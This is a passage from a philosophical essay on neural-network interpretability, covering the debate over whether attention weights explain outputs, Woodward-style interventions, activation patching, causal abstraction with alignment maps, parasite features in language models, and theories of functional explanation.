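| 5, 0, −1 | 3.9 | −0.3 |

Reversing the weights changes the decision in the second row but hardly matters in the first, where the hidden states are nearly alike. A recurrent network can easily produce hidden states this similar, because each one may contain information about the whole text. Jain and Wallace attribute their results to this mixing. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention agreed much better with the gradients. The correlation for film reviews was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network.

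### Retraining instead of scrambling

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights independently of the parts of the network that compute them, although training had adjusted these parts together. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single network would produce them all.

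Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a network finds more of the right cases with fewer false alarms. On news articles the score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so scrambling attention on that task could reveal little about attention in general. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

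Next they trained whole networks to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention could not change as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. On film reviews, one such network's attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405, and its F1 score matched the original's. Training for more divergence tended to move the predictions further from the original's, although on one set of short film reviews it barely affected them.

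They then tested whether the two kinds of attention were equally informative. They took a simple network that looks at each word without its neighbours and told it how much weight to give each one. The table shows its F1 scores with equal weights, with weights it learned for itself, with the original network's attention, and with attention from a network trained to be different:

| Task | Equal | Own | Original | Different |
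|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Except on the anemia task, the original attention was a much better guide. It contained some information about which words matter, even though the original network could often work without it. These findings are compatible because a weight can be good evidence about a word's importance without having much effect on the output, just as a barometer is good evidence about the weather without affecting it.

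Later researchers could not always reproduce the trained alternative. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention in two kinds of task: answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### The manipulation argument

Grimsley and colleagues agree that attention is not explanation, but they think the experiments went wrong in a way that no better experiment could fix. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

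1. A causal explanation of how one variable affects another has to come from surgical interventions.
2. An intervention is surgical only if the other relevant variables stay fixed.
3. The attention layer is entangled with the rest of the network, so nobody can change it while holding everything else fixed.
4. So nobody can intervene surgically on attention, and attention weights cannot causally explain an output.

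They see only two ways to respond to the experiments. Either Woodward's theory does not apply to attention, or it does and no one can establish a causal link between attention and output. They accept the second and recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations.

In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley extends the argument to whole networks. Grimsley argues that the units are so numerous and interconnected that nobody can separate one unit's value from the others', so surgical intervention on any of them is probably impossible. But Grimsley accepts that both 2019 studies showed that surgical intervention on attention is possible, and locates the problem in the rest of the network. This gives up the third premise for attention, the case that the joint paper was about.

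### What has to stay fixed

The first premise is stronger than anything in Woodward's theory. Grimsley and colleagues write that a successful explanation must be generated empirically through surgical interventions. According to the encyclopedia entry, causal claims can be true even when nobody can perform the intervention, as with the moon, and observation alone can sometimes support them. Their truth depends on whether there is a fact about what the intervention would do. A network's weights determine what an intervention on it would do, and a computer can calculate the result.

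Grimsley and colleagues support the second premise with a diagram in which a variable D affects a variable H only through other variables. They correctly say that we cannot hold those variables fixed, change D, and still see a change in H, and they infer that no surgical intervention can explain the relation between D and H. But Woodward's fourth condition allows those variables to change. It only requires that an intervention on D leave unchanged the causes of H that lie off the path from D to H.

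Their requirement is the test for direct causes, and D is not a direct cause. If every causal explanation had to pass this test, we could not explain a patient's recovery by a drug that works through the bloodstream, because the drug has no effect if we hold the contents of the blood fixed. We could also never explain a network's output by its input, since hidden layers always lie between them.

Part of the trouble may be the word "invariance", which Grimsley and colleagues use for holding a variable constant. In Woodward's theory, invariance is a property of relationships. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* describes a relationship as invariant if it remains stable under various changes to the system and its surroundings. For example, the rule that magnets attract steel is invariant because it still holds when we move the magnet.

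Grimsley's own example supports the weaker requirement. A study of diet and longevity has to control for income, a common cause of both, because richer people may eat differently and also live longer for other reasons. But controlling for cholesterol would hide part of diet's effect on longevity, because diet may affect cholesterol, which may in turn affect longevity.

A defender could reasonably answer that a causal explanation should trace the whole chain from D through each variable to H, not just report that D and H are connected. But we can trace the chain by intervening on one link at a time, and each intervention also has to satisfy only the four conditions.

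### Setting an activation exactly

The hidden states are a common cause of the attention weights and the output, because they determine the weights and also enter the weighted average directly. If changing the weights also changed the hidden states, we could not tell which of them had moved the output. Jain and Wallace controlled for this by computing the hidden states once, replacing the attention weights, and recomputing only the output. They note in the algorithm that the hidden states do not change.

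The random shuffles satisfy all four conditions. The program alone sets the new weights, it changes nothing else that affects the output, it picks the order at random, and the hidden states stay the same. The search for extreme weights is a less clear case, because the search program uses the hidden states to choose them, like the experimenter who looks at the air pressure before setting the barometer. Strictly, this breaks the third condition, but it does little harm because the researchers compared two outputs for the same text with the same hidden states, so only the weights could account for the difference.

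The method works for every unit in a network. Software can run the calculation up to a chosen point, overwrite one number and continue. Earlier activations have already been computed, so the change doesn't affect them, and any differences in later ones result only from it. The unit's value normally depends on thousands of others, as Grimsley says, but an intervention overrides that dependence, just as clamping a barometer's needle stops air pressure from moving it. Researchers in few other sciences can intervene so precisely. A biologist who gives an animal a drug to silence one group of cells has to worry about the drug's other effects, and can't repeat the experiment on the same animal from an identical starting state.

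Grimsley and colleagues also object that changes to attention do not produce smooth changes in the output, especially when the output is one of several labels. Woodward's theory does not require smooth changes. Moving a light switch causes a lamp to go on, although nothing happens until the switch has moved far enough. Besides, Jain and Wallace measured changes in the predicted probabilities, which can shift gradually while the label stays the same.

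A third response to the experiments is that Woodward's theory applies and the interventions were good enough to yield causal results. The main result was that, for many texts, large changes to the attention weights made little difference to the output, so the weights do not explain those outputs. For the positive diabetes cases, the changes did make a difference. Whether attention helps to explain an output therefore has to be tested case by case, and a theory of explanation cannot settle it in advance.

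This also affects Jain and Wallace's reasoning about "was" and "waste". They treat the two sets of attention weights as rival explanations of the same output. But the network used only the original weights when it scored the review. The other weights show that the score would have been the same if the network had used them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention might give an explanation, even if not the only one. Also, setting the weight on the hidden state for "waste" to zero does not remove the word itself, since other hidden states may carry information about it.

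### Impossible to manipulate, or too complex to follow?

Some of Grimsley and colleagues' claims are about what people can track or know, not about interventions. They hold that causal explanation becomes impossible once a causal chain has more relations than a person can keep track of. Grimsley also argues that nobody can establish a pattern of dependence in a system whose inner workings are unknown, and says this follows from the definition of a non-interpretable system.

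We can ask three separate questions about a pattern of dependence: whether it exists, whether anyone can discover it, and whether a person can understand it. In a network with known weights, the pattern certainly exists. We can discover any part of it by setting a variable and running the program, and the computer calculates the rest. A driver can discover that a car needs its battery to start, and be right about the cause, without understanding every part of the engine. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish understanding, the subject of the third question, from explanation.

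A follower of van Fraassen may still object that a causal account nobody can use explains nothing. This objection depends on a pragmatic theory of explanation and does not follow from Woodward's conditions on interventions.

Complexity does make causes harder to find, because one part can take over the role of another. The encyclopedia entry gives an example from genetics. One set of genes produces a trait, but if a geneticist disables it, a second set switches on and produces the same trait. This might suggest that the first set does nothing. To discover its role, the geneticist keeps the second set inactive and then varies the first.

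When Serrano and Smith removed the highest attention weight and the decision stayed the same, the hidden state might have been irrelevant, or the other hidden states might likewise have made up for its loss. Only combined interventions can tell these possibilities apart, but a network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units and about 10³⁰¹ possible sets, so nobody can test them all. A claim that a unit plays no part in an output will therefore usually be less secure than a claim that it does.

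### States that no input produces

Part of the worry behind the third premise remains, because a surgical intervention can put a layer in a state that no input produces. In the small network with the input (1, 0, 1, 1), setting the first unit of the second hidden layer to 0 changes the layer from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0). The final value falls to 0, and the answer changes from 0 to 1. The intervention is surgical and the unit is a cause of the answer, but none of the sixteen inputs puts the layer in that state. The inputs produce only four states of the layer, and in those states, whenever the first unit is 0 and the third is 1, the fourth is also 1.

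The result of this intervention is true of the network, but it is easy to misuse. It doesn't show that the network answers 1 whenever this unit is 0, because in normal operation the unit is also 0 for (1, 1, 0, 1), where the answer is 0.

Jain and Wallace admitted that the network might be unlikely to compute their altered attention weights. Grimsley says that ordinary training could just as easily have produced the altered weights as the original ones, but the experiments do not support this. Jain and Wallace never trained a network that produced their altered weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to produce alternative weights, those weights generally could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's did without affecting the predictions.

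Natural changes have the opposite problem. If we replace "waste" with "triumph" in the film review, the network computes new attention weights in the normal way, but the hidden states change too, so we can't attribute the new score to attention. Grimsley and colleagues are right about entanglement in the sense that attention never changes alone when the network runs normally.

One compromise is to copy an activation from a run on another input, so that each value is one the network computes on some input. But the activation of 0 in the example could have come from a run on (0, 0, 1, 1), and the combination of activations would still never occur. Copying the whole layer would avoid this, but we would no longer learn what the one unit does. Another option is a soft intervention, which adds something to a variable without removing its usual causes, as when researchers give people money on top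 of their normal income. A small addition to an activation keeps it close to its usual value, though the resulting state may still be one that no input would produce.

How much this matters depends on what is being explained. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if a unit failed is asking about an abnormal state, so an intervention that produces one gives the right answer. But if a patient wants to know why a normally working network classified her scan as dense, a result that appears only in states the network never reaches in normal operation is weak evidence.

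### Who intervenes, and on what

The third premise is also true of outsiders, such as a customer who can change a language model's prompt but can't set an activation. On Woodward's theory, their lack of access affects who can check causal claims but not which claims are true, just as claims about the moon's effects can be true although nobody can move the moon. Grimsley and colleagues warn that people who rely on faulty causal explanations may waste effort trying to change a decision through factors that had no influence on it. A loan applicant faces this risk if the bank shows her a picture of attention weights and nobody outside the bank can test whether changing them would have changed the decision.

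The remaining difficulty is choosing what to intervene on. According to the encyclopedia entry, some causal claims are unclear because we have no definite idea what changing the supposed cause would mean. For example, if a variable "animal" has the values lizard, kitten and raven, we can write an equation in which being a kitten makes an animal warm-blooded, but nobody knows what it would mean to turn a particular raven into a kitten. Other claims are ambiguous because there are several ways to change the cause, with different effects.

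"The effect of the word 'waste'" is ambiguous because we could measure it by deleting the word, replacing it with another, or setting the attention weight on its hidden state to zero. Each intervention is well defined, but they change different variables, so they can give different results. People arguing about which word was responsible first need to say which intervention they mean.

An activation is easy to define as a variable because it is a number in a known place. But few people want to know about a particular activation. They want to know, for example, what would have happened if the network had treated a review as sarcastic. No single number in the computer's memory is labeled "sarcastic", so a researcher who wants to intervene on this has to specify which activations count as treating the review as sarcastic. This is why causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler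 algorithm, requires an alignment map.

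## Does a successful intervention show how a network computes?

To intervene on whether a network treats a review as sarcastic, a researcher first has to find activations that carry this information. One way is to train a probe, a small separate program that predicts a feature of the input from the activations. But Millière and Buckner warn in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. If we threw the letters of a word into a pond, a good enough device could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of that information. According to the theories of representation they draw on, an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the network uses that information in its task, and the activation can misrepresent the feature.

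To check whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change its activations. In an ablation, they switch a unit off, usually by setting it to zero, and measure how much worse the network does. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that some researchers use the unit's average value instead, because zero may be a value the unit never takes in normal operation. An ablation can show that a unit matters, but not what it contributes. Activation patching replaces the unit's value with its value from a run on a different input. If we have a hypothesis about what the unit carries, we can predict the new answer, not just that the answer will change.

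### Patching the small network

Patching needs two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the chosen units.
2. Run it on the base as far as the layer that contains those units.
3. Overwrite their activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the rest of the calculation run and read off the answer.

We use (1, 0, 1, 0) as the base for the small four-input network. Neither pair matches, so the answer is 1. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0) for the base and (0, 0, 0, 0) for the source (0, 0, 0, 0). We copy the first two activations from the source, which changes the base's first hidden layer to (0, 0, 1, 0). The second hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), the final value is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer changes to 0.

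We should expect this if the network runs the following algorithm. Let B₁ be 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 otherwise, let B₂ be the same for the last two, and let the answer C be 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. For the base, B₁ and B₂ are both 0. The source's first two inputs match, so patching should set B₁ to 1 and leave B₂ at 0, which makes C 0.

Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a definition. We need an alignment map, the rule that says which network states count as which values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues use this one:

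- Each input stands for itself.
- B₁ is 1 if the first two hidden units are equal, and B₂ is 1 if the next two are equal.
- C is 1 if the final value is at most 0.
- The second hidden layer does not correspond to anything in the algorithm.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if translating after intervening always gives the same result as intervening after translating. In symbols, for every intervention i that the map covers,

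τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i),

where τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables and ω translates interventions. In the example, we can intervene on the network first and then translate the state we get. The first two units are both 0, so B₁ = 1. The next two are 1 and 0, so B₂ = 0. The final value is 0.01, so C = 0. Or we can translate the intervention into "set B₁ to 1" and run the algorithm on (1, 0, 1, 0), which also gives B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0.

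The first two hidden units depend only on the first two inputs, so the patched layer matches the one the network would compute for the source's first pair followed by the base's second pair, here (0, 0, 1, 0). The network answers all sixteen inputs correctly, so it also gives the predicted answer after every patch of this kind, and we don't have to test every combination of base and source.

A bad map can fail the test. Suppose someone thinks the first and third hidden units carry B₁. If we copy the values of those two units from the same source, the layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0) and the answer stays at 1, but the algorithm predicts 0.

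### States the map has to leave out

Now we force the first two hidden units to (1, 1) and keep the other two at 0. The second hidden layer becomes (2, 0, 2, 0), the final value is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the answer is 0. But the units in each pair are equal, so according to the map both pairs match and the answer should be 1.

| First hidden layer | Final value | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
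|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), unpatched | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), patched | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0), forced | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

No input produces the state in the last row, because the first unit is positive only if the first input is larger than the second, and the second unit is positive only if the first input is smaller. Equal units mean "match" only because, in normal operation, the units are equal only when both are 0. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a map to be partial, meaning it assigns no value to some states. With their equality rule, the map has to leave out (1, 1), or the algorithm would not be an abstraction of the network.

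Leaving it out does not affect ordinary patching, as long as we copy both units of a pair together. If we copied only the second unit from a run on (0, 1, 0, 0) into a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), we would get the forbidden state, even though each value is normal on its own.

We could also change the rule so that a pair matches when both of its units are 0. Then (1, 1, 0, 0) means that the first pair differs and the second matches, and the algorithm correctly predicts 0. The two rules agree on every state that an input produces, so we could not use ordinary patching to decide which is better. Even the new rule has to exclude extreme states. For (200, 0, 1, 0), the final value is 0.01 and the answer is 0, although both pairs count as different. Each exclusion also removes one way the explanation could have turned out wrong.

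### From units to directions

The designers of the small network gave each pair its own units. Training rarely produces such a clear separation. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same kind of task, no one could find sets of units that matched B₁ and B₂, but a suitable rotation of a layer's activations revealed both.

Suppose one unit holds a = B₁ + B₂ and another holds b = B₂ − B₁. Neither unit holds B₁ alone, but (a − b)/2 is B₁ and (a + b)/2 is B₂. Apart from scale, this conversion is a rotation. If the base has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, its units are (1, 1). If the source has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, its units are (1, −1). We convert both to B₁ and B₂, copy B₁ from the source into the base, and convert the base back, which gives (2, 0). This is the right state for B₁ = B₂ = 1, and copying either unit would not have produced it.

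In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance, so researchers find it with a method called distributed alignment search. A program patches the network using some rotation, compares the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts the rotation to bring the two closer, without changing the network's weights. The researchers then test the final rotation on pairs of inputs they did not use in the search. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

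Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, report a success with pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights. The model should continue "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They looked for a variable that records whether the subject is singular or plural. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, and they patched one of these. In the best layer, patching raised the log odds of the source's verb form against the base's by 4.3, which multiplied the odds by about 74. They also moved prompts to other points in the two-dimensional space and recorded which verb the model then favoured. Unpatched singular prompts already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produced plural ones. So the coordinate that distinguishes singular from plural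 subjects is also one that controls the verb.

### Every algorithm in every network

The success of such a search depends on which maps the program is allowed to try. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem long before researchers patched language models. They argued that, on simple theories of what it takes to run a computation, physical systems run computations far too easily, because we can always relabel their states to fit the computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the causal relations that the computation requires.

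Causal abstraction does require this, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with texts or digital images.
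- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer results from some set of activations.
- The network has a unit to spare for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one more in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild for a large model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random real-valued weights.

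The proof works because a layer whose activations are different for every input still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute the value the algorithm would give a variable, and put this value in its own coordinate. When we change that coordinate and convert back, the map can produce activations that make the remaining layers give whatever answer the algorithm predicts, so the map does all the computation needed to match the algorithm.

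The theorem does not apply to the small network, because its first layer gives (0, 0, 0, 0) for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). One algorithm stores the first input and compares it with the second one later. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0), storing a 1 should change the answer to 0 and storing a 0 should not. But patches from these two sources have the same effect on the network, so no map, however complicated, can make both predictions true. The algorithm is ruled out as an explanation because the network discards information that the algorithm needs.

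Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, for whether the giver was the first or the second person named. The maps were small neural networks in which every step could be undone. In models with random weights, which cannot do the task, patching with these maps gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time. On a version of the task with pairs, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent in an untrained network. The theorem does not cover these cases, since it assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem is even worse in practice than the theorem implies.

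The search for the required maps mostly succeeded for every algorithm except the one that stores the first input, as in the example above. Geiger and colleagues' comment that the maps proved strikingly difficult to find is true of that algorithm. Its score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99 per cent on those examples, but with the full training set of 1.28 million, the score was at most 55 per cent even on the training examples.

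Simpler maps were better at identifying which algorithm a network had been trained to use. The task used three pairs, and the answer was yes if the middle pair and at least one of the outer pairs matched. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, then answers yes only if both checks succeed. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a network to use the first algorithm in its second layer, linear maps gave that algorithm a perfect score and the other about 75 per cent. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm, it scored perfectly and the first scored about 65 per cent. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared in both networks.

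Researchers who allow any map can find mechanisms that aren't there, while those who try only linear maps may miss real ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general way out of it. The first risk seems to be a good reason to allow only linear maps. A unit starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so the next layer can easily use a feature that a weighted sum can pick out. But networks do not always store information this way. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, that encode a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the pattern's size.

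### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that linear maps can also mislead. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and a copy of it with one extra unit. The unit is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the two models always give the same output. Nevertheless, a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

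Call the inert unit's activation g. Suppose the model also has a number coordinate n, which is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and that the model outputs "are" when n is above 0 and "is" when it is below. Our map replaces g and n with g + n and n − g, which again is a rotation apart from scale. We copy only g + n from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man:

| | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
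|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| After patching | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The copied value differs between the sentences only because of the inert unit, but converting back puts half of the difference into n. If we had copied g alone, n alone, or both, the verb would have stayed "is". Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that affects the output.

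We cannot get rid of it by excluding states that no input produces. If g is 0 for subjects without a gender, the patched state is the one the model has after "The keys next to the counter".

A rotation can move n by at most half the difference in g. If singular subjects had n = −2, patching would raise n to −1 and the verb would not change. Linear maps that also stretch the activations can move n far enough to change the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another steers the output, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

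Real models already record many facts about a sentence that they do not use in choosing the verb, so they don't need an extra unit. Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched three language models for a variable that makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. In pythia-1b, a rotation with the two-coordinate linear adjustment shifted the verbs more strongly than a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, patching multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by up to about 17 with the adjustment and 8 without it. In GPT-2 Medium, the two methods did about equally well, with factors of about 12 and 13.

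This case is easy to dismiss in one respect, because strict causal abstraction would reject the algorithm. It requires the model and the algorithm to agree without any patching, but an unpatched, competent model continues with "is" after both "the man" and "the woman", while the algorithm predicts "are" after "the woman". The search succeeded only because the score measures how far patching shifts the odds.

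### Carrying the one

The addition case is harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions right. An obvious hypothesis is that it adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a variable that records whether to carry a 1. To test this, we can use "27 and 64", which requires a carry, as the base and "18 and 11", which doesn't, as the source. If we patch the carry variable from the source into the base, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

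Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues added the linear adjustment, they found a coordinate that passed the test on new sums. Without further checks, this would have looked like a discovery of how the model adds.

They then trained maps to make the same information about carrying change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, patching gave the predicted answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time. One of these maps could turn 91 into 84. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to subtract 7, so the success of the map for 10 is not evidence that the model carries this way.

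The researchers also removed the two-dimensional part of the layer that they had found using the map for 10. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed random parts of the same size. The ones digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of their 100 possible combinations, so a model that had lost the ability to carry should have made far more mistakes. The removal is not conclusive on its own because, as the researchers acknowledge, other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

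They also mapped how the model's answers changed across the two-dimensional space, as they had for singular and plural subjects. Sums with and without a carry differed in position along one diagonal, but all were in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. In the genuine case of number agreement, by contrast, the prompts were already in the regions that matched their outputs.

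### An earlier dispute about illusions

The parasite feature resembles what Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called an interpretability illusion in 2024. In Sutter, Yao and colleagues' account of the exchange, this illusion also combines two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other, a dormant direction, hardly varies in normal operation but would change the output if activated. Patching along a line between the two activates the dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues argued that the result misrepresents the model because the intervention relies on a direction that the rest of the network does not use.

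Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this is not a fault in itself, because a genuine representation may lie partly in a direction that later layers ignore. Suppose a network sets two units to 1 for plural subjects and to −1 for singular ones, and the next layer reads only the second unit. The network stores number in both units together, and copying both is a good intervention even though changing the first has no effect. Wu and colleagues also suggested that some of the illusions were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had evaluated them.

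Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored component proves nothing. But copying only the effective component gives different results in the two cases. In the network with two units for number, copying only the second unit from a plural sentence changes the verb, because that unit differs between singular and plural sentences. In the example with the inert unit, the map has supplied a connection that the model lacks, and copying only n from the woman's sentence to the man's changes nothing because n is the same in both.

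For this reason, Sutter, Yao and colleagues define parasite features by whether the two directions are causally unrelated. Their definition doesn't require the network to ignore one of the directions, or the steering direction to be dormant. They admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define, and offer only conditions that should normally be enough, such as that the two features are unrelated in the training data. Gender and verb number in English meet this condition, but carrying and the tens digit do not, so the addition case needed the additional experiments.

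### Should prediction decide which maps count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality theorem. They hold that any map that satisfies the matching condition shows that the network implements the algorithm, because the map gives researchers a reliable way to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a true claim of implementation may explain very little. We usually want to know what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training. They think a map is useful for explanation if it helps us predict such behavior, and that the best class of maps may differ from one kind of system to another.

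They illustrate the problem with a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit has two intermediate values, D₁, which records whether the first pair matches, and D₂, which is already the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step. The output copies D₂. If we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, then B₂ always records whether the last pair matches. Under this translation the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair first, although D₁ has no effect on the output, like the inert unit in the language model. To "set B₁ to 1" we have to set D₁ to 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the last two inputs, which adds to the circuit the step that the intervention is meant to reveal.

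Geiger and colleagues say that this translation would be a poor explanation because it would not help us predict new cases. If a child solves the task by comparing each pair, we can expect her to handle pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. We have no such reason to expect this of a system that merely permits the translation.

For prediction, we may sometimes prefer an algorithm that the network does not implement exactly. As we saw, the small network gives the wrong answer for some inputs with larger numbers, such as (1, 0, 200, 0). We could describe the network exactly by adding to the algorithm "unless both pairs differ, and one difference is more than 199 times the other". Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simpler, slightly inaccurate algorithm can explain better than an exact one, and it also lets us call the wrong answer an error.

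An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports the appeal to prediction. In the mango test, the sentences used for scoring were new, but the names in them were not. When the researchers used entirely different names for scoring, the map no longer worked in the untrained model, which showed that its earlier success there was a false positive. In the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear map scored fairly high.

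But parasite features can pass this kind of test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment, which should depend on the adjectives. They trained a map to make it depend on the noun instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. When they tested the map with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, patching still multiplied the odds of the predicted sentiment by about 37. The map generalized well because the model distinguishes food from entertainment in general and has a general way of expressing sentiment, and the map was wrong only about how the two are connected.

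Geiger and colleagues could answer that the map must also predict what the network does when nobody is patching it. The sentiment map would fail this test, since we have no reason to think that a model would call an impressive breakfast disappointing. The gender map would fail too. But the test would not rule out the carry map, because every correct method of addition, including carrying, predicts the same sum. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network raises the same difficulty, since two different algorithms passed the same intervention test on it.

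Predictions about new interventions are more useful here. If the coordinate that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found carried the 1, removing it should have spoiled the sums that need a carry, but it hardly affected them. Removal was a fairer test than patching because the search had trained the map to get patching right, but not to predict what removal would do.

Geiger and colleagues also claim that if we care only about one fixed system and one precisely defined behaviour, we can hardly ask for more than a map that satisfies the matching condition. The circuit with the idle value suggests that we can, because even without new inputs, we can see that setting D₁ by itself never changes the output. The intervention on "B₁" changes the output through D₂, so it is not a surgical intervention on D₁ in Woodward's sense. The patch in the language model likewise changes the verb through n, not through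 the unit that records gender. In both cases the causal claim is flawed, even if we don't want to predict anything.

Geiger and colleagues could reply that this argument assumes D₁ and D₂ are the circuit's real variables, when B₁ and B₂ describe it just as completely. The reply is weak for a circuit with labelled parts, because we can set D₁ without rewriting the rule for anything else. It is stronger for a layer of a language model, where the individual units may be no more natural as variables than some rotation of them. In that case, researchers have to show that the direction they patched varies in normal operation and that later layers use that variation. Nobody has yet shown this for a carry variable in Llama's additions, though the model may still have one, stored in a form that a linear map cannot pick out.

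## What is explained by saying what a part is for?

A functional explanation cites a part's job in a larger system. For example, researchers who looked for a carry variable in Llama's additions wanted a part of the model whose job is to carry the 1, and a coordinate that changed the sum when they patched it was not enough. Philosophers disagree about what gives a part its job, and about whether naming the job explains much before somebody has described how the part does it.

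### Why pumping is a function and thumping is not

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists say that pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect, even though doctors find the noise useful.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* starts the modern discussion with Ernest Nagel, who in the 1950s treated functional statements as shorthand for deductive arguments like Hempel's. For example, vertebrates circulate their blood and could not do so without a heart, so they must have hearts. This argument would explain why hearts are present, but it requires the premise that nothing else could circulate blood, and artificial hearts do.

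In 1975, Robert Cummins argued that a functional explanation shows how a system manages to do something, rather than why a part is present. We break the system's capacity down into simpler capacities, then show which physical structures have them. Human colour vision, for example, depends on three kinds of cone cell that respond differently to different wavelengths, and on connections that combine their responses. A part's role function is what it contributes to the capacity we are explaining.

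This account seems to count too many effects as functions. If we want to explain how the body makes sounds, making noise is a function of the heart. If a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe happens to work as a one-way valve, it has a function too, because it contributes to the pipe's control of the flow. Cummins accepted that researchers' interests determine which capacity to explain, so there is no further fact about which of the heart's effects is its real function. But he thought a functional explanation was interesting only if the parts' capacities were simpler than the whole's and different in kind. The dirt example fails this test, because blocking the flow in one direction is most of what the pipe does.

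Selected-effect theorists such as Ruth Millikan hold instead that a part's function is the effect it was selected for. Our ancestors' hearts helped them survive and reproduce by pumping blood, not by making noise, so pumping explains why there are hearts today. This answers Nagel's question without claiming that only a heart could pump. It also allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that no longer pumps is still supposed to pump, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. On Cummins's account, we can say only that the diseased heart has stopped contributing to circulation.

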